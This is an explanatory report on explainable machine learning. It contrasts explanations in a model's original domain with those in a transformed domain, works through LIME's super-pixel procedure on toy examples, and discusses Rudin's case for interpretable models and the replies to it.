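# Original-domain and transformed-domain explanations of machine-learning models, with LIME's super-pixels as the main example

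## What does it mean to state an explanation in the original or in a transformed domain?

In explainable machine learning, the explanation domain is the set of terms used to explain a model. A model is a program that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into a list of probabilities for what it shows. It calculates the output from features and parameters. Features are the numbers the model takes as input, such as the colour values of a photograph's pixels or a loan applicant's age and income. Parameters are numbers inside the model that training has set, such as the weights by which a neural network multiplies its inputs, and they stay the same from one input to the next. An explanation can use these numbers as its terms, or it can use others, such as regions of the photograph or the words of an English sentence.

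*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) is a checklist of properties that people should report when they publish or deploy an explanation method. Item O4, "Explanation Domain", distinguishes between original and transformed domains. Explanations usually refer to the model's parameters, or to examples from the data and their features. Sokol and Flach call this the original domain. An explanation that comes "in a different form" is in a transformed domain. They give two examples from image classification. A natural-language description can replace a saliency map, which is a picture that shows how much each pixel mattered to the output. Super-pixels, which are connected groups of similar neighbouring pixels treated as single units, can replace raw pixel values. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented in *Why Should I Trust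 You?* (2016), introduced the use of super-pixels in explanations.

The entry uses "original" for both the model's parameters, which are the same for every input, and the features of the data. An explanation in terms of features usually concerns a single input. It might show which parts of a photograph, or which facts about an applicant, affected the output. Whole training examples also count as original, as when a bank shows an applicant the past cases most like hers. The distinction between parameters and features matters because a person may understand one but not the other. In a linear regression that predicts house prices from floor area, a buyer can understand both. In a neural network that predicts loan defaults from age and income, the features are easy to understand but the parameters are not. In a network that takes pixels as input, a person can learn very little from individual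 parameters or pixel values.

### One photograph, four explanations

For example, Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, ran a photograph of a dog in the snow through Inception v3, an image-classification neural network, which returned "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. (Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, give 84% for what appears to be the same picture.) An explanation of this prediction should show why the network returned that label.

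One could answer with the network's weights and all the arithmetic that leads from the pixels to the 83%. That answer would be complete, but a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, and Molnar points out in *Methods Overview* that a person has no chance of following them. People call a network a black box when its owner hides the internals or, as here, when the internals are open to inspection but nobody can understand them.

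Pixel attributions are the next option. An attribution is a number that measures how much one unit of the input contributed to an output, and a saliency map shows the attributions of all the pixels as a picture. The terms are still the network's own input features, so this explanation stays in the original domain. It is also very long. Sokol and Flach scale images to 256 by 256 pixels in their 2024 experiments, which makes 65,536 attributions for one photograph. In practice people group the pixels by eye, noticing where the bright patches fall and saying "the head". Ribeiro and colleagues argue for changing the terms because it is unreasonable to expect a user to understand a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, even if the user can see every weight.

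LIME does the grouping beforehand. Sokol and Flach divided the dog photograph into 11 segments. LIME covers and uncovers segments, records the network's probability each time, and fits a linear model whose coefficients are the explanation. In *LIMEtree* the two largest are 0.4, for segment 3, and 0.3, for the adjacent segment 7. The linear model is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the outputs of the one under study. Its coefficients are parameters, which could mislead someone who reads O4 quickly, but they are the surrogate's parameters, not the network's. They refer to segments, which the network does not take as input, so the explanation is in a transformed domain.

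Finally, an explanation could be a sentence, such as the made-up example "The network answered 'Eskimo dog' because of the pointed ears and the thick fur." Ears and fur are neither weights nor pixel values, so this explanation is also in a transformed domain.

The attributions, the super-pixel weights and the sentence are all post-hoc explanations, because a separate procedure produces them after training. An ante-hoc explanation instead comes from the predictive model itself, as the feature weights of a linear regression do. Any post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model, and there are two ways to assess how wrong it is.

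Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the model it approximates. When Sokol and Flach filled each segment of the dog photograph except segment 3 with its own mean colour, the network's probability for "Eskimo dog" was still 77%. With segment 7 visible too, it rose to 81%, a gain of 4 points, whereas the surrogate's coefficient of 0.3 would suggest a gain nearer 30. Sokol and Flach attribute the mismatch to the linear model, which cannot represent how neighbouring segments depend on each other, and to the segments themselves. In the *Fact Sheets* they divide fidelity into soundness, which is agreement with the model, and completeness, which is how far an explanation carries over to other cases. Their fact sheet for LIME marks its explanations as not complete, because the eleven weights hold for only one photograph.

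Faithfulness, the more demanding notion, is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge will rely on it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a study of explanations for models that combine images and text, adds that even an objectively correct explanation may be unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion another way. For example, an explanation that cites the dog's pointed ears and thick fur is unfaithful if the network relied on the snow, even if the dog has both features.

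This is hard to measure because researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly. They use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explaining language models, the results can vary by task and model.

### Domain, medium, transparency and audience

Three other items on Sokol and Flach's list are easy to confuse with the domain. One is the explanatory medium (O2), the form in which an explanation is delivered: a statistical summary, a visualisation, text, a formal argument, or a mixture of these. The sentence "each additional square metre adds 2,000 euros to the predicted price" is text, but it contains only a feature of the model and that feature's coefficient, so its content remains in the original domain. A saliency map and a picture with coloured super-pixels are both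 visualisations, but only the second is in a transformed domain.

On this view, Sokol and Flach's first example is slightly imprecise, because turning a saliency map into a sentence changes the medium and usually the domain too. The domain changes because the sentence refers to ears rather than pixels, not because it uses words.

The same method can produce explanations in either domain. In the LIME fact sheet, Sokol and Flach note that for tabular data (rows of named features such as age and income), LIME can explain a prediction using either the unchanged training features or ranges of them, such as "age between 15 and 18". The first kind of explanation is in the original domain, and the second is in a transformed one.

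Item O5 concerns transparency, including whether people can understand the features themselves. Sokol and Flach contrast an explanation that refers to the temperature of a room with one that refers to the "squared sum of a room temperature and its height". If a model takes that second quantity as its input, an explanation that uses it is in the original domain, yet practically nobody can use it. An explanation can therefore be unclear in either the original or a transformed domain. LIME needs understandable features for tables but not for images and text, where it replaces the features with segments and words. Sorting a table's values into ranges does not remove this need, because "squared sum between 400 and 500" is no clearer than the exact figure.

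The audience (O6) also matters. A doctor and a patient need different explanations of the same diagnosis, and a person can know medicine without knowing machine learning, or the other way round. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that machine-learning practitioners may be able to read a small Bayesian network (a diagram of how variables depend on one another), while lay people may prefer a short list of weighted features. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) defines explainability as reasoning applied to transparent insights into a system, which a particular group of people interpret using their background knowledge.

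In *Taxonomy of Explainable ML*, a set of slides on the checklist, Sokol uses a music service to distinguish audience, medium and domain. The audience is listeners with no training in machine learning, the medium is short snippets of text, and the domain is general musical notions, such as genre and pace, that the listeners should already know. Whether this domain is original or transformed depends on the recommender's inputs, which the listener never sees. It is original if the recommender takes genre and pace as inputs, but transformed if the recommender works from raw sound, because someone has had to translate between the sound and those notions.

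The word "domain" can also mean a subject area, which adds to the confusion. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) uses it in this sense when it argues that a description of a trained model should use the terms of the model's domain and avoid foreign ones, above all in fields such as medicine where errors can do serious harm. Blood pressure and age are already medical terms, so an explanation of a model that takes them as inputs can follow this advice and stay in the original domain in Sokol and Flach's sense. Pixels are not medical terms, so explaining a network that takes X-ray pixels as inputs in the language of medicine means leaving that original domain.

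### Four kinds of transformation

Sokol and Flach treat the transformed domain as a single category, although super-pixels and sentences have little in common. This report divides it into grouping, change of basis, concepts and language, a division that appears in none of the works above. For each kind, it helps to ask whether one can recover the original numbers exactly from the new terms.

Grouping combines many features, or many values of one feature, into a single unit, and super-pixels are the main example. LIME represents the dog photograph as a mask, a list of 11 ones and zeros showing which segments to keep and which to cover. The mask for the unaltered photograph is 11 ones, which contain no information about the dog. Recovering the pixels requires the stored photograph and the outlines of its segments. Sokol and Flach observe that with these, and a fixed rule for what covers a removed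 segment, the conversion back to pixels is exact; the same is true of a sentence split into words, if the word order is kept.

Even so, 11 segments allow only $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ versions of the photograph, and these can't reveal some of the model's behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures as "retro". Sepia is a property of the whole image, so no pattern of present and absent segments can express it. The weights are also harder to map back to pixels than the mask, because the 0.4 for segment 3 doesn't determine how much each of its pixels contributed.

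Tabular data loses more information in the transformation. Suppose a feature has the value 70 and the explanation replaces it with the range from 40 to 80. Someone who has only the range can only guess a value within it at random. A zero in the mask is even less specific, since it stands for every other range. Sokol and Flach consider this loss partly useful because it shortens the description, and people often need a shorter description to understand it. They ask that the grouping discard only redundant information.

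A change of basis keeps all the information and rearranges it. A basis is the set of components in which one writes a signal as a sum. Take two neighbouring pixels with brightness $a$ and $b$, and describe them instead by their sum $s = a + b$ and their difference $d = a - b$. The way back is exact:

$$a = \frac{s+d}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{s-d}{2}.$$

Now suppose a model computes the score $3a + b$. Substituting gives $2s + d$. The first pixel has three times the weight of the second in the original terms, and overall brightness has twice the weight of contrast in the new terms. Both descriptions of the function are complete and correct. Rewriting an image or a sound as a sum of frequencies works the same way with many more components, and it loses information only when someone drops or rounds components to make the result shorter. Even when the rewriting is exact, a person may find frequencies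 harder to think about than pixels.

Concepts are named properties, such as "fur" or "striped", that researchers look for in a network's activations, the intermediate numbers that its layers compute. The activations usually can't be recovered from the concept scores alone, because two photographs can score the same on "fur" and "snow" and still differ in thousands of activations. Someone who also stores the remainder, the part of the activations that the concepts don't cover, can rebuild the original numbers. But the remainder has no name, so an explanation that includes it no longer uses only named properties.

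A description in language has no inverse, because a sentence such as "A dog with pointed ears in the snow" fits many different photographs. A bigger worry than the lost detail may be that the sentence need not come from the model's calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss systems in which a separate component, trained on example explanations, writes the explanation. This training favours plausible text but does not guarantee that it is faithful.

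## When are the model's own parameters and features clear enough to explain it?

A person who can follow a model's own calculation doesn't have to wonder whether a separate explanation matches it. Suppose a linear regression predicts house prices in euros from floor area in square metres and the age of the building in years:

$$\text{price} = 50{,}000 + 2{,}000 \times \text{area} - 1{,}000 \times \text{age}.$$

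For a house of 80 square metres that is 30 years old, the model's whole calculation is to start from 50,000 euros, add 160,000 for the area and subtract 30,000 for the age, which gives 180,000. The same coefficients apply to every other house, so one more square metre adds 2,000 euros if the age stays the same.

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions about the features. One starts with the question at the top, such as "Is the area above 100 square metres?", and follows the branch for each answer until a branch ends in a prediction. The answers along the way explain that prediction.

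### Conditions for reading a model directly

A model's own parameters and features are clear enough to explain it only if the model is small. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person could work through every step from input to prediction in a reasonable time. He argues that linear models and trees don't automatically pass this test, because a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a regression with thousands of terms or a very deep tree. Size is also a bigger obstacle to understanding the whole model than to understanding a single prediction. For example, a tree with ten levels of questions can have 1,024 endpoints, but each prediction takes only ten answers.

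The features also have to mean something to the reader. Lipton's second test, decomposability, requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. It rules out models with anonymous or heavily engineered features, even if their arithmetic is simple. A regression on two columns called "x12" and "x31" is easy to compute by hand, but someone who doesn't know what the columns contain can't interpret the result.

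The coefficients of a linear model can be compared only if its features are on comparable scales. If the house-price model took area in square centimetres, the coefficient for area would fall from 2,000 to 0.2 and area would look trivial next to age, although every prediction would be the same. Sokol and Flach therefore list normalised features as an example of what is required to explain a linear model with its weights. Decision trees don't have this problem, because a split at 100 square metres separates the same houses in any unit.

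Correlation between features is harder to deal with. Suppose every room in the training data measures 20 square metres. A model that adds 2,000 euros per square metre then gives the same predictions as one that adds 40,000 per room, or one that adds 1,000 per square metre and 20,000 per room, so the data can't be used to choose between them. Lipton's example is a model of flu risk in which the coefficient for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. If old people get vaccinated more often and also catch flu more easily, the vaccination coefficient in a model without an age column may include the added risk from old age. The coefficient would still describe the model faithfully, but it would mislead a reader who took it as a fact about vaccines.

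Generalised additive models replace each coefficient of a linear model with a curve and add up the curves' values. For example, the predicted price could fall with a building's age for sixty years and then rise. A person can read each curve separately. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes these models as highly interpretable if they are simple enough, but harder to interpret when there are more than two classes to predict.

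### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should use readable models for decisions such as bail and parole, instead of training black boxes and explaining them afterwards. She reasons that a separate explanation that matched a black box everywhere could replace the black box, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and users may not know where.

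An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still use different features from the model. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a linear model to the scores from COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a linear model could approximate the scores by using race even if COMPAS doesn't use it.

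She also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. CORELS, an algorithm that builds short lists of if-then rules, minimises

$$\text{error} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, CORELS includes a rule only if it reduces the error on the training data by at least one percentage point. CORELS produced three rules from records in Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else, the model predicts no arrest. Rudin reports error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which requires more than 130 factors. If each factor has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of the forms will contain a mistake ($1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$).

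The COMPAS comparison shows that three rules can match a secret model, but that model may not be complicated. Rudin believes its formula would be readable if its owner published it. A 2018 credit-scoring challenge run by the company FICO provides better evidence that simple models can match complicated ones. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but Rudin and her co-authors submitted an additive model instead. She reports no difference in performance between the two approaches.

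Rudin explains such results with the "Rashomon set", the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. When finite data leave this set large, it probably contains a readable model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the argument, noting that someone who builds a readable model can choose among many good candidates, while a surrogate has to approximate one particular black box. Rudin presents this as a theory. Finding the readable candidate can also take a lot of computation.

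How much accuracy readable models lose depends on the data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by Hand that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares logistic regression and single decision trees with XGBoost, which combines many trees. It scores them by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights all classes equally. On five of seven datasets, the better of the two readable models came within 0.05 of XGBoost. On the other two, it scored 0.10 and 0.19 lower. *Transparent AI* (2025) suggests that the gap may be larger for high-dimensional data and subtle patterns.

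*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real tabular datasets. A type of additive model and a method that searches for formulas were best at predicting numbers, but no method was consistently ahead at predicting classes. The benchmark can help someone choose among these methods, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy they lose against a black box. *General Pitfalls* seems right to advise measuring this case by case, by starting with a linear model or a tree and adding complexity only if the gain in accuracy justifies it.

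The replies to Rudin mostly accept that post-hoc explanations are approximations but dispute what follows from this. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that people rely on doctors' explanations even though these don't describe the workings of doctors' brains either. They cite a study by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change with its input. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, compares post-hoc explanations to the simplified models that scientists routinely use. Oh argues that researchers can learn about the phenomenon under study from post-hoc explanations if they state the limits of the approximation and test the resulting hypotheses.

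Rudin's argument also has a gap, because it rules out only a simpler explanation that matches the whole model, and a statement can be true of a model without describing all of it. For example, "Adding a square metre raises this prediction by 2,000 euros" may be exactly right about a black box's prediction for one house. The replies to Rudin are weaker where someone needs to challenge a decision, since an explanation that helps users on average is of little use to a defendant if it gives the wrong reason in his case.

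### Undoing the preprocessing

A readable type of model doesn't help if its features confuse people. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes work in five fields, including child welfare, where social workers who screen reports of possible abuse received a risk score from a linear regression with over 400 features. Most of their confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation, even though people had chosen the features by hand and described them in ordinary words. One feature was "role of child is sibling is FALSE". One expert could not imagine why missing birth dates for two parents should lower the risk.

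Zytek and colleagues also reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features. Only 30 offered any definition, and only one measured interpretability directly in a user study. Their taxonomy separates several properties that the word "interpretable" covers. In a model that predicts a car's top speed, horsepower is understandable. Normalised horsepower is readable, because the words are familiar, but people can't easily reason about its values. Colour is understandable but not meaningful, since nobody expects it to affect speed. A feature named "x12" is unreadable, even though it might predict speed very well.

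Preprocessing causes many of these problems. Data scientists rescale columns, split categories into several columns and combine correlated measurements to help the model train or predict. Some of these steps are easy to reverse in the explanation.

Take a model with a coefficient of 1.5 on a standardised temperature, $(T - 20)/5$, where 20 degrees is the average in the data and 5 is the standard deviation. Multiplying out gives

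$$1.5 \times \frac{T - 20}{5} = 0.3\,T - 6.$$

The model adds 0.3 per degree, and the $-6$ goes into the constant term. The coefficient of 1.5 was also correct, but it was the increase per five degrees, which a reader could not have guessed. Both versions give the same prediction for every temperature.

Weighted sums can also be taken apart. Principal component analysis replaces correlated columns with a smaller number of weighted sums, called components. If a model has a coefficient of 2 on the component $0.6a + 0.8b$, then

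$$2\,(0.6a + 0.8b) = 1.2a + 1.6b.$$

This expansion is exact, but its coefficients need careful reading. Model training determined only the 2. The ratio of 0.6 to 0.8 came from the component analysis, which depends on how the inputs vary and not on the output. So the larger coefficient on $b$ correctly describes the model but is poor evidence that $b$ matters more in the world. Also, if a component combines a hundred columns, the expanded version has a hundred coefficients.

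One-hot encoding turns a categorical feature into a set of yes-or-no columns. A house's position relative to the sea might become "inland = 0" and "near bay = 1". Suppose an attribution method gives these columns contributions of +5,000 and +12,000 euros. If the method's contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and some baseline, as they do in SHAP, one can add these two and report +17,000 euros for "position = near bay". The reader then doesn't have to wonder how *not* being inland could be worth 5,000 euros by itself.

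Sokol and Flach's feature, the squared sum of a room's temperature and height, is different. A value of 529 could come from 20 degrees and 3 metres, or from 20.5 degrees and 2.5 metres, so the two measurements can't be recovered from it. Keeping them on file solves only part of the problem. A model with coefficient $w$ on this feature computes

$$w(T + h)^2 = wT^2 + 2wTh + wh^2,$$

and the effect of a small rise in temperature is $2w(T + h)$ per degree. That is $46w$ in a 20-degree room 3 metres high and $26w$ in a 10-degree room of the same height. There is no single coefficient for temperature to report, and adding degrees to metres has no physical meaning to begin with.

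Averages lose information in a similar way, since many different pulse curves have the same mean. Heart surgeons who worked with Zytek and colleagues found some aggregated features less useful than the original signals. The team's remedy was to show the stored signal next to the feature. This gives the surgeon context, but dividing the mean's contribution among the moments of the recording would reveal nothing more about the model, because the model received only the mean.

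An explanation in degrees is in the original domain if standardisation counts as the model's first step, because the input is then the temperature in degrees. If the model starts after standardisation, degrees are technically a transformed domain. The label matters little here, since degrees and standardised values can be converted exactly into each other.

### Pyreal and its user studies

Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *Pyreal*, software that automates such conversions for tabular data. It tracks four versions of each feature: the original, the one the model uses, the one the explanation algorithm uses, and the one people understand best. A location might start as latitude and longitude, become a set of one-hot neighbourhood columns for the model and a single category for the algorithm, and be shown to people as "Oceanview (San Francisco)". If a step has no inverse, the software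 either skips it or stops converting.

Some of these conversions are riskier than changing units. In one example, Zytek and colleagues add the contributions of latitude and longitude and assign the total to the neighbourhood. The total is correct for the house being explained, but a model that takes coordinates may treat two houses in the same neighbourhood differently, and the neighbourhood's name hides this. Zytek and colleagues leave a formal check of the converted explanations' fidelity to future work.

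To test the results, 94 people recruited online each rated ten charts of SHAP contributions from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). Each person saw converted features for one dataset and the model's own features for the other, and which dataset had the converted features varied from person to person.

| Participants | Converted features | Model's own features |
|---|---|---|
| Little data experience, no real-estate background | 3.06 | 2.40 |
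| More data experience, no real-estate background | 2.73 | 3.01 |
| Real-estate background (housing charts only) | 2.88 | 2.72 |

Comments from the first group may explain why the ratings differed. Of 23 people who said why the unconverted charts were less useful, 21 had trouble with the features or their normalised values. One asked what "-0.58 bedrooms" meant. With converted features, people more often questioned the model itself, for example by objecting that income influenced the price too much.

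In a second study, 20 new participants saw both versions side by side. Those with little machine-learning experience chose the converted one in 110 of 120 comparisons, and the others chose it in 61 of 80. The preference among the more experienced group seems inconsistent with the first study, in which people with more data experience rated the model's own features higher. Both studies measured how useful people found the charts, but neither tested whether they understood the model correctly or made better decisions. Still, the preference among people with little experience is large, and exact conversions don't make the explanation less faithful to the model.

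### Why pixels are harder

When a network classifies photographs, there is often no preprocessing worth undoing, because its inputs are already the raw colour values. Researchers have found ways to attribute the network's output to each of these values without fitting a surrogate.

Gradient attribution extends the idea of a coefficient to a neural network. If $f(x)$ is the network's score for "Eskimo dog" on a photograph $x$, the gradient for pixel value $x_i$ is

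$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the score changes when only that value changes by a tiny amount. In a linear model this rate is the coefficient and is the same for all inputs. In a network it differs from photograph to photograph.

It can also miss a feature that matters. Let a model's output equal $x$ up to 1 and stay at 1 beyond that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, because a small change has no effect, although going from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline $x'$, often a black image, to the actual input:

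$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the full change in the output. With many pixels, the attributions add up to the photograph's score minus the baseline's score. The attributions also depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is a black image, a pure black pixel has $x_i - x'_i = 0$, so its attribution is zero even if it belongs to a dog's nose that the network relies on.

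Both methods use the network's own parameters and inputs, but a pixel has no fixed meaning for the reader. The age column of a table contains an age in every row, whereas the pixel in row 120 and column 85 may be part of an ear in one photograph and snow in the next. Moving the camera slightly changes the pixel's value without changing what the picture shows. Neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated, so the rooms-and-area problem occurs across the whole image. Even three well-chosen pixels would not explain why a photograph shows a dog, and Rudin, who recommends short models for tables, says that "sparsity in pixel space does not make sense".

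People therefore look at the pattern in a saliency map, which can mislead them. Rudin shows that the maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for one photograph of a husky. A map can show where the network is sensitive without showing how the network uses that part of the picture. Rudin criticises researchers for publishing only the map for the correct label, which hides this problem.

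Other tests from that period were also discouraging. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Adebayo and others, which found that some methods produce reassuring explanations even for untrained models. An untrained network has learned nothing about dogs, so if its map looks as convincing as a trained network's, the map can't be evidence of what the trained network has learned. A 2022 study by Adebayo and others found that explanations may fail to reveal when a model relies on an accidental correlation. Oh cites a 2024 proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that widely used attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Oh also notes that methods designed for a specific question can be more reliable than general ones such as SHAP or integrated gradients.

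The evidence that critics and defenders discussed in 2025 was therefore mixed. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Senoner and others in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also saw saliency masks. This is compatible with the unfavourable results, because a radiologist can use a highlighted region to decide where to look again without learning how the network judged it. The 2026 benchmark by Billa and colleagues covers only tables, so it isn't evidence on this question.

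For images, Rudin proposes building a network that calculates with recognisable parts. She describes one that identifies birds by comparing patches of a new photograph with patches from training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the weighted similarities to reach a label. These similarities are the model's actual calculation, and she reports accuracy close to that of the original black-box networks. Readers still have to guess what two matching patches have in common, because the network provides no description of it. In the caption to her example, Rudin writes that one comparison "seems to" concern the bird's head.

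## How does LIME turn an image into super-pixels and weights?

Rudin's bird classifier avoids unreadable pixels by replacing the network, while LIME keeps the existing network and explains it with more readable features. Ribeiro and colleagues reasoned that the features a model uses may not make sense to the person reading the explanation. For example, a text classifier may take word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers standing for words, but its users think in words. LIME therefore separates the model's features from the interpretable representation, which is a mask over units that a person can recognise, such as words or super-pixels.

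This separation also lets LIME explain any classifier. LIME sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs, without using its weights or gradients. Someone choosing between a neural network and a random forest can therefore get explanations of both in the same units. The drawback is that these units come from applying a segmentation algorithm to the photograph, and the model may not use anything like them.

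### From a photograph to a list of weights

The LIME software most people run differs in some details from the method in the 2016 paper. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the software's default settings for images.

LIME first divides the image into super-pixels with quickshift, an algorithm that treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position. Pixels that lie close together in this space go into the same super-pixel. In Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments, quickshift produced about 60 super-pixels per image on average.

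LIME then generates 1,000 random masks. For each mask, it flips a fair coin for every super-pixel to decide whether to keep or cover it. Sixty super-pixels allow more than $10^{18}$ masks, so LIME tries only a tiny sample of them.

The network can't take a mask as input, so LIME turns each mask back into a picture. If pixel $u$ belongs to super-pixel $j$, its new value is

$$z_u = z'_j\,x_u + (1 - z'_j)\,\bar{x}_u,$$

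where $x_u$ is the pixel's original value, $\bar{x}_u$ is the fill, and $z'_j$ is 1 if the mask keeps the super-pixel and 0 if it covers it. The default fill is the super-pixel's mean colour, while the 2016 paper used grey.

The network next classifies all 1,000 pictures, and LIME records the probability the network assigns to one label for each picture. Each label needs its own explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues explained three labels that the Inception network had given a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar: "electric guitar" (32%), "acoustic guitar" (24%) and "Labrador" (21%). *LIME*, a 2016 University of Washington introduction to the method, reports that the explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which looks much the same on both kinds of guitar.

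Finally, LIME fits a linear surrogate to the masks and their probabilities. Pictures that resemble the original count for more in this fit. Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 .$$

Here $x$ is the photograph and $f$ is the network's probability for the chosen label. Each $z'$ is a mask, and $z$ is the picture made from it. $G$ is the set of permitted surrogates and $g$ is one of them, in this case

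$$g(z') = w_0 + w_1 z'_1 + \dots + w_d z'_d$$

for $d$ super-pixels. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ is the importance of the picture $z$ in the fit, and $\mathcal{L}$ adds up the surrogate's squared errors with these factors. $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complicated surrogates. The explanation $\xi(x)$ is the surrogate with the smallest total, and readers see its weights $w_1$ to $w_d$.

Ribeiro and colleagues set $\Omega$ to infinity if more than $K$ weights differ from zero, so an explanation can use at most $K$ super-pixels. Finding the best $K$ exactly would take too long, so they choose the super-pixels with lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then fit the weights of the chosen super-pixels by ordinary least squares. By default, the software instead uses ridge regression, which shrinks all the weights slightly but removes none. It then highlights the super-pixels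 with the largest positive weights, usually five.

The factor $\pi_x$, known as the kernel, defines which pictures count as close to the original. In the default software it is

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad D = 1 - \sqrt{1 - t},$$

where $t$ is the fraction of super-pixels that the mask covers and $\nu = 0.25$ is the kernel's width. A picture with a tenth of its super-pixels covered gets a factor of 0.98, one with half covered gets 0.50, and one with nine tenths covered gets 0.02. Coin flips rarely produce the first kind. With 60 super-pixels, fewer than 1% of masks cover under 20 of them, so LIME's "local" surrogate mostly learns from half-hidden photographs. The sampling in the 2016 paper includes more lightly covered ones, because it first draws the number of super-pixels to keep, with every number equally likely.

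The default kernel also doesn't account for size, so covering a tiny super-pixel has the same effect on $D$ as covering one that fills half the picture. VisuaLIME's *Image segmentation*, the documentation for another implementation, advises against this distance when segments differ greatly in size. It recommends comparing the pictures themselves, as Ribeiro and colleagues originally suggested for images.

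### A photograph with three parts

Suppose a segmentation divides a photograph of a dog into head, body and snow, and write $h$, $b$ and $s$ for the three entries of the mask. Let the network's probability for "dog" be

$$f = 0.05 + 0.50h + 0.15b + 0.04s + 0.10hb.$$

The last term is an interaction that adds 0.10 only when the head and the body are both visible, and no linear surrogate can reproduce it. With three parts there are only eight masks, so LIME could try them all.

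| Visible parts | Network | Unweighted fit | Default kernel's factor | Fit with default kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0003 | −0.013 |
| snow | 0.09 | 0.065 | 0.24 | 0.028 |
| body | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.24 | 0.214 |
| body, snow | 0.24 | 0.265 | 0.76 | 0.255 |
| head | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.24 | 0.564 |
| head, snow | 0.59 | 0.615 | 0.76 | 0.605 |
| head, body | 0.80 | 0.775 | 0.76 | 0.791 |
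| head, body, snow | 0.84 | 0.815 | 1 | 0.832 |

In a first fit, all eight masks count equally. Uncovering the head raises the probability by 0.50 if the body is hidden and by 0.60 if it is visible, so the head's weight is the average, 0.55. The same averaging gives weights of 0.20 for the body and 0.04 for the snow, and the intercept is 0.025. For the whole photograph, the surrogate predicts $0.025 + 0.55 + 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.815$, while the network gives 0.84.

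With the default kernel, and ignoring the small effect of ridge regression, the weights become 0.577, 0.227 and 0.041, and the intercept −0.013. The prediction for the whole photograph improves to 0.832. The prediction for the fully covered picture gets worse and turns negative, which is impossible for a probability, but that picture has almost no influence on the fit.

Now suppose the segmentation puts the head and the body into a single super-pixel, with mask entry $u$. Only four masks remain, and on all of them the network computes

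$$f = 0.05 + 0.75u + 0.04s.$$

A linear surrogate with weights 0.75 and 0.04 now fits exactly. The 0.75 includes the 0.10 from the interaction, because the head and the body always appear and disappear together.

The perfect fit doesn't make this the better explanation. Merging the parts removed every mask that separates the head from the body, and those were the only masks on which the network's interaction could cause an error. A network that ignored the head and gave the body the full 0.75 would receive the same explanation. We can therefore use fidelity to compare surrogates that use the same units, but not to choose the units, because each choice changes the set of pictures on which LIME tests the surrogate.

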